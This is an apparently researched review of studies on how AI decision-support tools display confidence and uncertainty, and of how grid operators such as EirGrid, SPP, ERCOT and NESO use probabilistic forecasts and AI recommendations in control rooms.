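A screen could show confidence as a number or a colour, and a recent comparison found that neither was clearly better. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people, about half of them students, to play customer-service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies, and the participant chose one. Half the participants saw a decimal such as 0.57 beside the replies, and the other half saw a green, yellow or red light. For two of the emails, the AI ranked the right reply second instead of first.

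Across all ten emails, people chose correctly 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with lights. Both groups did better than the AI's 80%, probably because they could check each reply against the email. But everyone saw some form of confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether either display was better than none. The two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they rated the task.

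The groups differed on three emails. The group shown decimals did better on two of them (51 of 53 people correct against 41 of 51, and 51 of 53 against 43 of 51), and the group shown lights did better on the third (45 of 51 against 35 of 53). Markus and colleagues attribute this to the AI's errors, but they first name the fourth and ninth emails as the ones with errors, then discuss the sixth and ninth. The emails also came in a fixed order and may have differed in difficulty, and none of the three differences would be significant after correcting for the number of emails tested. The differences could suggest ideas for later tests, but they aren't evidence for either display.

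One of those ideas is worth testing on operators. In the ninth email, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, but both had a yellow light, which gave people a reason to compare them. In the sixth email, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, and the second reply had a red light, which may have discouraged people from considering it. Depending on where the designer sets the boundaries between colours, the lights can therefore make slightly different scores look equal or lead people to reject a reply that is only moderately doubtful.

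In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024), online workers forecast college admissions with a model's help. They were more likely to adjust their use of the model to its uncertainty when the display grouped that uncertainty into coarse, ordered levels. How much they relied on the model also depended on how difficult the task was.

### Showing every answer that is still plausible

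Conformal prediction, which adds a margin of error to a number, can also turn a single answer into a list of possible answers. Suppose an AI tool gives a probability to each of six possible causes of an alarm. For each of 99 past alarms, the utility notes the probability that the tool gave to the true cause. It then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 20%, the screen lists every cause of a new alarm that has a probability of at least 20%. As long as new alarms resemble the old ones, the list will contain the true cause at least 90% of the time. A longer list means that the tool is less able to tell the causes apart.

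Trials of such lists have had mixed results. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the truth equally often. This suggests that the varying length is itself useful information. But in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), people who labelled easy images did no better with conformal lists than with the AI's best guess, and sometimes did worse. The conformal lists had some advantage for images unlike the training data, especially when the lists were short.

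People may also do better if they have to choose from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found this in an image-labelling study with 2,751 participants. People who could choose an answer outside the list were less accurate, because they did so too often when the right answer was on it. Copying this rule in a control room would be unwise, because a 90% list omits the true cause up to one time in ten, perhaps in the kind of unusual event that an experienced operator would recognise, and the operator remains responsible for the decision.

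### When the score is high and wrong

A serious objection to confidence scores is that a high one may persuade people to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have questioned. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of inflated scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo showed, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed.

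| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy over people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct on average) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overstating confidence by 10 points removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice, because people accepted more wrong answers. Understating it was similarly harmful, because people rejected more right answers. Only about a quarter of those who saw inflated scores noticed the scores were too high, and most thought they were appropriate.

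Warning people that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated did not improve their final results in a second experiment by Li and colleagues, with another 126 people. Participants were told whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and got feedback on each practice question. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but participants also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more good advice. A utility that finds its tool's scores are 10 points too high should therefore correct the scores rather than tell operators to subtract 10.

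Every group in these experiments saw a score, so the experiments don't show that an inflated score is worse than none. The evidence on that comparison is weaker. In the skin-cancer task, people switched to wrong advice in 8 of 18 cases (44%) without a score and in 38 of 68 (56%) with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the medical questions, people accepted somewhat more wrong answers when they saw a percentage, but overall agreement didn't change significantly. Rechkemmer and Yin found that confidence had little effect on behaviour. The objection is plausible, but the evidence firmly supports it only for badly calibrated scores.

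An answer with a well-calibrated confidence score of 95% will still sometimes be wrong, and people then need other evidence. Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with explanations on two tasks, using an AI that was right on six of ten questions. In the first, 100 students solved visual puzzles. Students who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation accepted 84% of right answers and corrected 16% of wrong ones. Those who saw it with a probability for each possible answer accepted 76% and corrected 38%. These differences were not statistically significant, and no addition clearly improved on showing the AI's answer alone.

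In the second task, 80 students answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test, with these results.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

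Here the AI often gave its wrong answers a very high probability, so the numbers were little use as a warning. Its explanations contained an argument that students could compare with the question. Only the group that saw the explanations did better than the AI alone, and it still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Each group had just 20 students, and the two tasks used different AI models, so the contrast between them may not be due to the tasks. It does fit the rule that an explanation is most useful when the reader can check it against something other than the AI, as an operator can when a tool cites a voltage or a line on the network diagram.

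### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people form their own view. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to do this: asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Markus and colleagues add that such methods take more mental effort.

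People can still be swayed by an AI's advice after making their own decision. In the skin-cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet they switched to it in 46 of the 86 cases where the AI was wrong and disagreed with them. When the AI agreed with them, they changed their minds in only 6 of 375 cases, and their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100. That extra confidence is justified only if the two judgements are independent. An operator and an AI tool that rely on the same wind forecast can easily agree and both be wrong.

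Giving a first answer can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In another puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 27 students, those who were least sure of their first answer adopted a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time, and those who were most sure did so 36% of the time. This helps if people know when they are right, but their confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin warn of a related bias, in which people who decide first may judge the AI by how often it agrees with them.

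How much a delay matters depends on the decision. Zhang and colleagues made people wait ten seconds before submitting each prediction. In an alarm flood of 1,000 an hour, two or three new alarms would arrive during such a pause. For a redispatch decision with an hour to spare, writing down a preliminary view would take up very little of the available time. Operators who dislike the extra step may also enter any answer to get past it, and the tool would then wrongly record that answer as an independent judgement.

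Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which tools give evidence for and against each option and let people weigh it. The diagram that Villavicencio and colleagues tested was similar, although it still gave an answer, and people who saw it checked fewer outside sources. A tool that lists reasons for and against opening a line should therefore draw them from measurements and simulations that the operator can check, not from the language model alone.

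A utility could also ask for an independent view only when the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of this afterwards, rather than in a trial, from the answers of the puzzle group that had seen probabilities. They used the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the student's. This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, mostly because students would have rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, though they would also have corrected slightly fewer of its wrong ones. It would probably have failed on many of the logic questions, where the AI was often just as sure of its wrong answers.

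## How have control rooms used probabilistic forecasts?

Grid companies have had access to probabilistic forecasts of wind and solar power since about 2005, but most kept planning with single values. Those that use the probabilities usually convert them into an amount of reserve, the spare power they keep ready in case a forecast is wrong. Their operators then see a number of megawatts or a warning light, and seldom see a percentage.

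### Why most companies kept single-value forecasts

Wind and solar power have made forecast errors large enough to affect a whole grid. Lerner (2022), of the forecasting company ENFOR, reports in *Probabilistic Forecast Use in Market Operations* that demand on the island of Ireland ranges from about 3,000 MW on a summer night to about 7,000 MW in winter, and that wind output has reached 4,471 MW. If wind farms produce 20% less than a forecast of 3,000 MW, other sources have to supply 600 MW at short notice. Unlike a single-value forecast, a forecast that gives a range can show whether an error of that size is likely at a given time.

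Companies were slow to see the need for probabilistic forecasts. In 2012, L. W. Jones of the equipment maker Alstom interviewed 33 transmission companies around the world for a study funded by the US energy department. Only 25% considered information about uncertainty important in the control room, the lowest rating in the study. Corinna Möhrlen, who runs the forecasting company WEPROG, describes these results in a post for ESIG, an association of power-system specialists. About five years after Jones's interviews, she found little change in her own study of companies in the power market, which drew on 24 responses and 15 interviews. In 2021, Giebel, who coordinates forecasting research at the international collaboration IEA Wind, still saw "some superficial interest from end users, but little adoption".

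Software was one obstacle to using probabilistic forecasts. *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) explains that energy management systems, the programs that control rooms use to run the grid, work with single values throughout. An operator can enter 1,200 MW for wind power at 19:00, but not a range from 1,060 to 1,340 MW or a set of 50 scenarios. Somebody has to reduce the forecast to one number first, so the program's calculations don't account for the uncertainty.

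Many people also didn't know how to use the forecasts, which fits Hodge and colleagues' finding that the industry did not understand what the forecasts contained. *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experiments* (Möhrlen, 2020) suggests that operators and analysts may understand probabilities better than their managers do, though this is an impression and was not measured.

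Others doubted that the forecasts would be worth the money. Bessa (2022) points out in *Decision-making in energy markets under uncertainty* that they don't necessarily lower a company's total costs or raise its total profits. Much of their value may come from avoiding a few very expensive days, and a short trial may not include one.

Most companies considered uncertainty in a rough way. In the ESIG study, 90% of respondents used several forecasts or suppliers. If three forecasts disagree widely, an operator has a reason to be careful, but three are too few to reveal rare events.

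The few early users of uncertainty forecasts were mostly island grids, grids with more than 30% wind and solar power, or companies where an employee or consultant had brought in the knowledge. Möhrlen's examples include Hawaii, Hydro-Québec and the Portuguese transmission company. An isolated grid can't import much power to cover a forecast error, so its operators gain more from knowing how large the error could be.

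### Selling wind power before a storm

In January 2020, IEA Wind and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin released an online game that let people compare the two kinds of forecast. Players sold the next day's output from an offshore wind farm. Turbines shut down in very strong wind, typically at about 25 metres per second, so a storm can cut a farm's output from full power to nothing. In each of 12 cases (Möhrlen and colleagues report 20, but other accounts give 12), players sold either all or half of the output, with these payoffs:

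| Amount sold | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All | −5,000 | 5,000 |
| Half | 0 | 2,500 |

If p is the chance of a shutdown, selling everything earns 5,000 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p on average, which is 5,000 − 10,000p. Selling half earns 2,500 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

5,000 − 10,000p = 2,500 − 2,500p, that is, when p = 1/3.

Players should therefore sell half when the chance of a shutdown is above one-third, and everything when it is below. This threshold depends on the price of replacement power. If a shutdown after selling everything cost 10,000 instead of 5,000, the threshold would fall to one-fifth.

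Players first saw three single-value forecasts of power and one of wind speed, and made a choice. They then saw ranges for power and wind speed, drawn from an ensemble of 75 forecasts and shown as nine bands from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and could change their choice. The forecasts did not include the chance of a shutdown, so players had to work it out. For example, if the 60th percentile of wind speed is above 25 metres per second, there is at least a 40% chance of wind above that speed.

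Estimating the chance of a turbine shutdown from the graphs could be difficult. In one case that Möhrlen and colleagues show, only the 80th percentile and above crossed the wind-speed limit, which suggests a 20–30% chance. But the power graph showed a drop in the 10th to 40th percentiles, which suggests at least 40%. A player who used only the wind-speed graph would have sold everything, and one who used only the power graph would have sold half. The graphs can differ because gusts sometimes shut turbines down when the average wind speed is still below the limit.

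Möhrlen and Fleischhut (2020) report in *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative* that players changed 18% of their choices, or about two in 12, after seeing the ranges, and that 91% of players changed at least one. According to Bessa, 48% of players changed their minds in one case and 23–30% did in three others. With the ranges, players made more correct decisions, took fewer risks and earned slightly more.

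The improvement was smaller than some summaries suggest. The slides by Möhrlen report that 70% of participants did equally well or better with probabilistic forecasts, whereas Giebel (2024), in *Forecasting for the Weather-Driven Energy System*, writes that 70% did better. About 10% changed nothing and so had the same result both times, so at most 60% did better and about 30% did worse. The best score was 27,500 with probabilistic forecasts and 25,000 without, a difference equal to what a player gains by selling everything instead of half in a single case without a shutdown.

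The ranges also made players' final scores more alike, shrinking the spread of the middle half by 33%. Möhrlen and colleagues see this as a benefit for organisations that work in shifts, because decisions would depend less on who is on duty. But in one case, players agreed on the wrong choice. The forecast showed little uncertainty, so they expected no shutdown and took the risky option of selling everything. They probably took the narrow band to mean low risk, but it shows only that the forecasts in the ensemble agree. If those forecasts agree on a wind speed close to the turbines' shutdown limit, a small error can make the difference between full output and none.

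Because everyone saw the single values first, the game can't separate the benefit of the ranges from the benefit of reconsidering. Some players may also have been reluctant to reverse a choice, which would hide part of the ranges' benefit. Möhrlen and Fleischhut called the game "not yet a structured experiment".

Nobody knows how many players were working operators, and there may have been none. The game was open to the public and saved no information about its players, though Bessa describes them as people from the energy industry and Giebel also mentions academia. Accounts of the number of players range from 105 to 120. The task was also closer to a trader's job than an operator's, although a grid company faces a similar choice when it decides how much wind power to count on.

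### A better test with few results

A second game, released in 2021, is a fairer test of probabilistic forecasts. *Behavioural decision-making Experiments in weather-driven Energy Systems* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Giebel, 2022) describes the design. Each player makes 20 decisions using only single-value forecasts and 20 using only probabilistic forecasts. The computer randomly chooses which set comes first and shuffles the cases within each set.

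After each choice, players rate their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. They then learn whether a shutdown occurred and how much money they have. The game can therefore test whether ranges help people judge how sure they should be, and how they react after a false alarm. Players also report their work experience, so the results could show how operators differ from other players.

The full results don't appear to have been published. In a December 2021 webinar, *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty?*, Möhrlen, Fleischhut and colleagues (2021) showed preliminary charts for 50 players with the comment "Similar tendency". In an abstract, Möhrlen, Fleischhut and colleagues (2022) promised to present the results at a conference in September 2022, but the slides from that conference contain only the design. In an interview with Jørgensen (2025), Möhrlen said the two games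 had shown where the barriers to probabilistic forecasts were. The stronger design has so far added little evidence that ranges improve decisions.

Water managers and emergency services have similar games. IEA Wind's *Decision making under uncertainty* lists one in which the player runs a town's reservoir for two rounds of five years, and another in which the player decides on 16 days whether to request more firefighters before a possible storm. These games let people practise with many rare events in a short time, but they don't show how real reservoir operators or fire services use forecasts.

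### Turning a probability into reserve

A control room can use a probability without showing it to anyone. The company decides what chance of running short it will accept, and software calculates the reserve that keeps the chance that low. If the accepted chance is r, the required reserve is the amount R for which

probability that the forecast error exceeds R = r.

Here the error is how far the power supplied falls short of the forecast. With 1,000 equally likely scenarios and an accepted 1% chance that the reserve is too small, the reserve has to cover all but the ten worst scenarios.

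The choice of r follows the same logic as the action threshold. Another megawatt of reserve is worth holding if the chance of needing it is greater than its cost divided by the cost of being a megawatt short. A company that accepts a 1% chance of running short is therefore acting as if a missing megawatt cost 100 times as much as a spare one.

Recalculating the reserve each day can save power without adding risk. Suppose half of all days are calm and half are gusty, and the standard deviation of forecast errors is 200 MW on calm days and 600 MW on gusty ones. A grid company accepts a shortage in 1 of every 365 periods. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the company needs the following reserves.

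| Method | Calm days | Gusty days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reserve every day | 1,530 MW | 1,530 MW | 1,530 MW |
| Reserve set for each kind of day | 560 MW | 1,670 MW | 1,110 MW |

Both methods leave the grid short equally often over a year. But a reserve that stays the same every day, like the fixed wind-power margin described earlier, is too small on gusty days and nearly 1,000 MW larger than the company needs on calm days. Real forecast errors are often more extreme than a normal distribution predicts, so the actual amounts would probably be larger.

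### Southwest Power Pool

Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, shows probabilities to specialist staff. It formed an Uncertainty Response Team in 2018. ESIG's *Utilizing Probabilistic Forecasting at SPP*, by two SPP employees, describes the team's work. The team assesses demand, renewable output and power-plant outages, and accounts for past forecast errors in similar weather. It then plots net load against available generating capacity, with coloured lines showing net load at confidence levels from 50% to 99.5%.

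If a high forecast line comes close to the available capacity, the team can recommend starting plants that need a lot of notice, rescheduling planned outages or warning others on the system. If a line rises above all available capacity, Southwest Power Pool may have to cut off some customers unless it can import power. Seeing several levels, rather than a single reserve figure, lets the team match its response to the risk. For example, it might postpone maintenance because of a 1% chance of a shortage, but start an expensive plant only if the chance is 10%.

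Southwest Power Pool could check these lines against its records fairly quickly. If the top line is accurate, net load should stay below it 99.5% of the time and exceed it for about 44 hours a year. Many of those hours would cluster in bad weather, but a few years of data would still reveal a line that was much too low. ESIG reports no such check and gives no figures for the team's effect on costs or shortages.

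### EirGrid

EirGrid, Ireland's grid company, converts forecast probabilities into a reserve amount before operators see them. According to Lerner, whose company supplies the forecasts, software generates 1,000 scenarios of wind power at each update and finds the largest drop in each one over periods of one, three and eight hours. It then selects the drop that only 2% of scenarios exceed. Calculating the drop within each scenario avoids the problem in the earlier net-load example, where the middle line of a band didn't show how quickly net load could rise.

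The reserve for wind depends on the difference between this drop and the drop in the single-value forecast. If the single-value forecast shows a 300 MW drop over three hours and the 2% figure is 900 MW, wind uncertainty adds 600 MW to the requirement. The calculation also allows for errors in the demand forecast and for losing the largest single source of power, about 500 MW. EirGrid uses three periods because some standby plants need more notice than others. The short-term forecasts look 36 hours ahead and update every 15 minutes.

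Operators get a traffic-light alert when the available reserve comes close to the requirement. The light is quick to read but, like the amber alert discussed earlier, doesn't show how likely a shortage is. EirGrid has included this reserve automatically since 2020. Lerner says the design lowers operating costs, but gives no measurements of savings, shortages or operators' responses.

### ERCOT

ERCOT in Texas also converts uncertainty into megawatts. It has used a probabilistic rule, updated daily, to set its non-spinning reserve, which comes from sources that are not running but can start at fairly short notice. The rule uses past data, the solar forecast and the expected state of the grid. Spain's grid company has used a probabilistic method for another kind of reserve, and Portugal and Spain have used one to decide how much power can flow between them.

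Under such a rule, an operator can follow the reserve requirement without interpreting a probability, and existing software can handle the requirement as a single value. This probably explains why reserve rules have spread more easily than probabilistic displays. Nobody appears to have published a study of how ERCOT's rule affects operators' decisions.

### Britain's system operator

Britain has gone further in letting control-room staff see the risk and choose how much to accept. National Grid ESO, now the National Energy System Operator (NESO), used to recalculate its reserve levels only twice a year, when the clocks changed. Evans, Kalair and colleagues at the Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, built a prototype that recommends how much reserve to hold for each half-hour of the next day (*Dynamic Reserve Setting*, 2022).

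The prototype's machine-learning models predict the total error from wind, demand, power plants and cables to other countries. Within this total, errors can offset each other. If wind power is 500 MW below its forecast and demand is 300 MW below, the grid needs only 200 MW of reserve. The target is a reserve that exceeds the total error in all but 1 of 365 cases.

The "1 in 365" chance applies to each half-hour period. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the error should exceed the reserve in about 48 of them, or 24 hours in total. A manager who took the figure to mean one bad half-hour a year would underestimate the risk by a factor of 48. As with a "30% chance of rain", people need to know what the probability refers to.

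In tests on past data, the prototype's four-hour-ahead recommendations led to fewer and smaller shortfalls than the old method. National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) describes the version that followed. On a dashboard, the user chooses an acceptable chance of a shortfall and sees how many megawatts of reserve it requires. An operator can compare, say, a 1% risk with a 0.3% risk before deciding whether the lower risk is worth the extra reserve.

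The dashboard also shows how much each input, such as wind or solar conditions, contributed to the recommendation. The control room had required any new method to include an explanation, and National Grid ESO reports that its engineers received these explanations well.

Overall, the new models recommended 380 MW less reserve against power shortages than the existing method, and performed equally well for reserve against surpluses. A smaller reserve is an improvement only if shortages don't become more common. National Grid ESO says the recommendations matched its chosen level of risk better, but gives no count of shortfalls for this version. The British results also come from comparing one calculation with another, so they don't show whether operators followed good recommendations or corrected bad ones.

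The developers found it hard to get operators' opinions because control-room staff worked shifts and were often too busy for meetings. The project therefore relied on an engineer who had moved to an office job but still worked one control-room shift a week. Staff had so many different views on how to present the data that the developers made the display adjustable. The next step in 2023 was to run the models in shadow mode, in which staff could examine and comment on the recommendations.

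By 2026, according to Smith Institute's *Trustworthy AI series, part two*, the tool showed uncertainty with each recommendation and operators made the final decision. The consultancy doesn't report how often operators changed a recommendation or whether their changes helped. NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* mentions savings of £368 million, but these came from a wider programme to improve the company's grid balancing, so the figure doesn't measure the tool's value.

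### Newer systems in 2026

More grid companies now include uncertainty in their calculations. *Dynamic Reserve* (2026) describes how MISO, which runs the grid in much of the US Midwest, uses machine learning to forecast uncertainty and set reserve requirements in its electricity markets. In Britain, NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* sets out plans to calculate reserve separately for different regions, because some regions need more than others.

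NESO is also developing Volta, a new system for deciding which power plants should run. Its planned features include probabilistic scenarios for the state of the grid and displays to help operators understand the situation (Woodhouse, 2026). Volta could remove the old obstacle of software that accepts only one value. NESO has scheduled the first trials, alongside the existing control-room system, for late 2026 (*Volta Programme*, 2025).

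Bessa proposes a "meta-forecast", which predicts how uncertain the next forecasts will be, to help operators decide whether to act now or wait for a better forecast. A reserve rule doesn't help with that decision. Suppose an operator sees possible congestion 30 hours ahead and will get new forecasts 18 hours and 2 hours before it. Waiting for the 18-hour forecast may be worthwhile if it will probably be much more certain, but if it will probably be almost as uncertain, the operator gains little by waiting and may pay more for the power needed to relieve the congestion.

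## What happened when AI recommendations were put before operators?

Reserve rules convert uncertainty into a reserve requirement in megawatts before operators see it, but when AI recommends an action, the operator has to judge whether the advice is right. Three published evaluations, two in grid control and one at a paper mill, tested AI advice with a total of 13 people. They help explain why people ignored one tool and mostly liked the other two, but none measured how often operators accept wrong advice.

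### ACAT: one engineer and seven problems

ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool) is a prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. It recommends what to do when a contingency analysis predicts that losing a piece of equipment would push the grid beyond its limits. An algorithm compares the grid's present state with states known to be stable and works out steps to reach a stable one. A neural network trained on simulated cases then checks whether those steps would cause new problems. The recommendation appears as text on a large screen in the control room.

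*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ACAT with a single participant. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time operation. He was therefore an expert user, but not an operator on shift. Over parts of three days in a replica control room, he worked on seven problems on a simulated grid, each with and without ACAT. Without it, he had only an operations manual and his own knowledge.

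After each problem, the engineer rated his trust on a five-point scale covering reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. In five of the seven problems, his average rating was between 1.7 and 2.3 for ACAT and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the manual's procedures. On the first problem he rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but these ratings fell on the second problem and then stayed low. LeClerc's students gave up almost as quickly on a computer's advice about salting roads.

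Two measures of workload gave different results. The engineer rated his workload about the same with and without ACAT. But a chest sensor measured variation in the time between his heartbeats, and this variation falls as mental effort rises. The sensor data suggested that he worked harder with ACAT on three of the six problems with enough data, and clearly suggested easier work on only one.

ACAT had no clear effect on performance. The engineer was slower with it on four problems and faster on three, including one that he solved immediately from memory. On average, he was faster without ACAT if the three repeat attempts are counted, but slightly slower without it if they are excluded. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT objectively helped on two problems, because he solved them with smaller changes to the grid. One attempt with ACAT is too little evidence for that conclusion, and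 he had already solved one of these problems without it.

The engineer often ignored ACAT's advice, for good reasons. ACAT identified equipment by number instead of by the substation names operators know, so interpreting its advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it. It also recommended cutting off customers too often. Operators do this only as a last resort, and the engineer never needed to. ACAT did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power plants.

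Wenskovitch and colleagues call this disuse, but that term is accurate only if the advice was worth following. They did not set out to establish which recommendations were right, so we can't tell from the study whether the engineer trusted ACAT too little or judged it correctly.

Neither paper describes a confidence score or any other display of uncertainty in ACAT. The engineer said he had seen too little of the tool to know how reliable it was. A record of its past accuracy might have helped him, and a calibrated score might have shown him which recommendations to check more closely, but the study tested neither.

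The laboratory planned a larger study with several engineers. In separate work at PNNL, a trainer periodically questioned operators from four utilities during simulator sessions to measure how well they understood the situation. The same method could show whether operators who use an AI tool lose track of the grid.

### GridOptions: several plans instead of one

Operators already use TenneT's GridOptions, which puts it further along than ACAT. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI decision-support tools in a control room. The tool searches up to 24 hours ahead for switching actions that would prevent congestion. It favours plans that are both good and different from each other, and operators can compare several.

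This is a form of Miller's "evaluative AI", which leaves the operator to weigh the options. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) expect this approach to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but their study did not test that.

All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part, one at a time, in the control room. Each answered a questionnaire about AI and worked through 11 small tasks. Three of them then used the tool freely on a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded what they did. These three also rated the tool's usability and their own workload. The researchers chose two of them for doing very well on the small tasks and the third for doing less well.

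| Measure | Operators | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 11 tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools and acceptance of them | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators' steps | 3 | 99.3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, and the other four asked questions but also finished. This is good evidence that TenneT's operators can use the tool. The workload score of exactly zero is less informative, because it suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how the tool performs under pressure. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ in a stressful situation. The trust score measures the operators' general attitude to AI, including their low familiarity with it, not whether they believed a particular plan.

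The perfect match with the expected steps also has a drawback, because everything the tool shows depends on the data loaded in the first step. Operators choose which day and version of the grid data to load, then look for congestion, compare plans and check the load on individual lines, all inside GridOptions. If an operator loads an outdated version, the plans and the checks will be wrong in the same way and will appear to confirm each other.

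Viebahn and colleagues say that the test included no situations in which the AI gave a poorer solution. It therefore can't show whether comparing several plans helps operators notice a bad one. In describing the evaluation, they also don't mention any probability, range or confidence score beside the plans.

Offering an operator several plans doesn't show how likely each one is to work. Suppose GridOptions offers four plans that each keep every line within its limits if the wind forecast is right. If the wind is stronger than forecast, all four could fail together. An operator who takes four plans to mean four independent chances of success would be too confident. This overconfidence matters more when the grid has little room for error, and Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) write in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that volatile renewable power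 leads to more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins.

### Forecasting brightness at a paper mill

Of the three evaluations, only *Designing for Uncertainty in AI* (Ljungberg and Kjellberg, 2026) focuses on uncertainty. The two students wrote it as a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with the engineering company ABB. They interviewed six operators at Holmen's Braviken paper mill and observed a seventh at another company. They then designed a prototype screen that shows forecasts of the brightness of bleached pulp, and evaluated it with four operators at Braviken.

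In the interviews, experienced operators said they often departed from the mill's standard recipes, while newer ones mostly followed them or asked a colleague. Both groups wanted to know how certain a forecast was and which measurements it used. Several wanted to check that the AI used the same factors they did. The operator at the other company said colleagues there had removed an earlier forecasting system because its predictions were inaccurate.

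Operators disagreed about whether to show how accurate past forecasts had been. One said that without such a record they would take the forecasts "with a pinch of salt". Another warned that a record would give "a false sense of security", because conditions at the mill always change. Ljungberg and Kjellberg concluded that the record should include only forecasts made under conditions like the present ones.

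Counting only forecasts made in similar conditions makes the record more relevant but also much shorter. If there were only ten such forecasts and eight were right, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A screen that showed "80% correct" without the number of cases could create the false security that the operator warned about.

The prototype showed confidence as a percentage and on a gauge, and drew a blurred area around the forecast line. The four operators saw an example with 42% confidence. Most took this as the chance that the forecast would match the actual outcome, and Ljungberg and Kjellberg count that as correct. But brightness varies continuously, so a forecast almost never matches it exactly. The percentage has a clear meaning only with a stated margin, as in "a 42% chance that brightness will be within one point of the forecast".

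One operator said the number alone was not very informative and wanted to know whether the predicted brightness was acceptable and why the system was uncertain. Another thought 42% was still more reliable than the mill's current manual method. One did not understand the blurred area, and one doubted any forecast based on the mill's poorly calibrated sensors.

The operator with the least relevant experience said he would have to rely on the system. A wrong forecast is most dangerous for a user like him, who would know little that could help him question it. Several operators also saw the system as a way to justify their decisions afterwards, which could encourage them to follow advice they doubt.

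The thesis ends with six guidelines for the design of such systems:

- Base the design on the users' context, experience, needs and tasks.
- Reduce mental load and clutter.
- Show how certain or confident the system is.
- Explain predictions clearly.
- Show past performance, with the conditions at the time.
- Offer "what-if" analysis, which lets operators change an input and see how the forecast responds.

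These guidelines are sensible, but the evaluation tested them together in one prototype, with no other version for comparison, so it can't show which of them helped or whether any of them improved decisions. What-if analysis can also mislead operators, because it shows how the model responds to a change. If the model represents the bleaching process incorrectly, the operator will get wrong answers to what-if questions too.

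Ljungberg and Kjellberg dropped a seventh guideline, to communicate both positive and negative outcomes, because ten designers, engineers and students had struggled to apply it in workshops and no operator had asked for it. The second reason is weak, because the research on phrases such as "unlikely" suggests that wording can push people towards a decision without their noticing. Operators may therefore not think to ask for protection against it.

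### eGridGPT and other language-model assistants

The alarm dashboard that Choi presented in 2026 is part of eGridGPT, a larger project to build an assistant that understands operators' questions, runs simulations and recommends actions. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, then called NREL, described the design in 2024.

The main safeguard is a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses live measurements. When an operator asks a question, the language model drafts possible actions, and the twin simulates them before the operator sees any. The system passes on only the workable ones. The operator can add a complication, such as a failure of communications equipment, and the twin simulates the actions again. A further filter removes actions that could cause serious harm, such as disconnecting a critical line. The operator makes the final choice from the remaining actions.

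NREL also planned to test the model on the examinations that North American system operators must pass. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) add that the industry should set standards for particular tasks, such as contingency analysis, and might require independent audits. An examination is a useful minimum test, but it can't show whether operators will recognise the model's mistakes.

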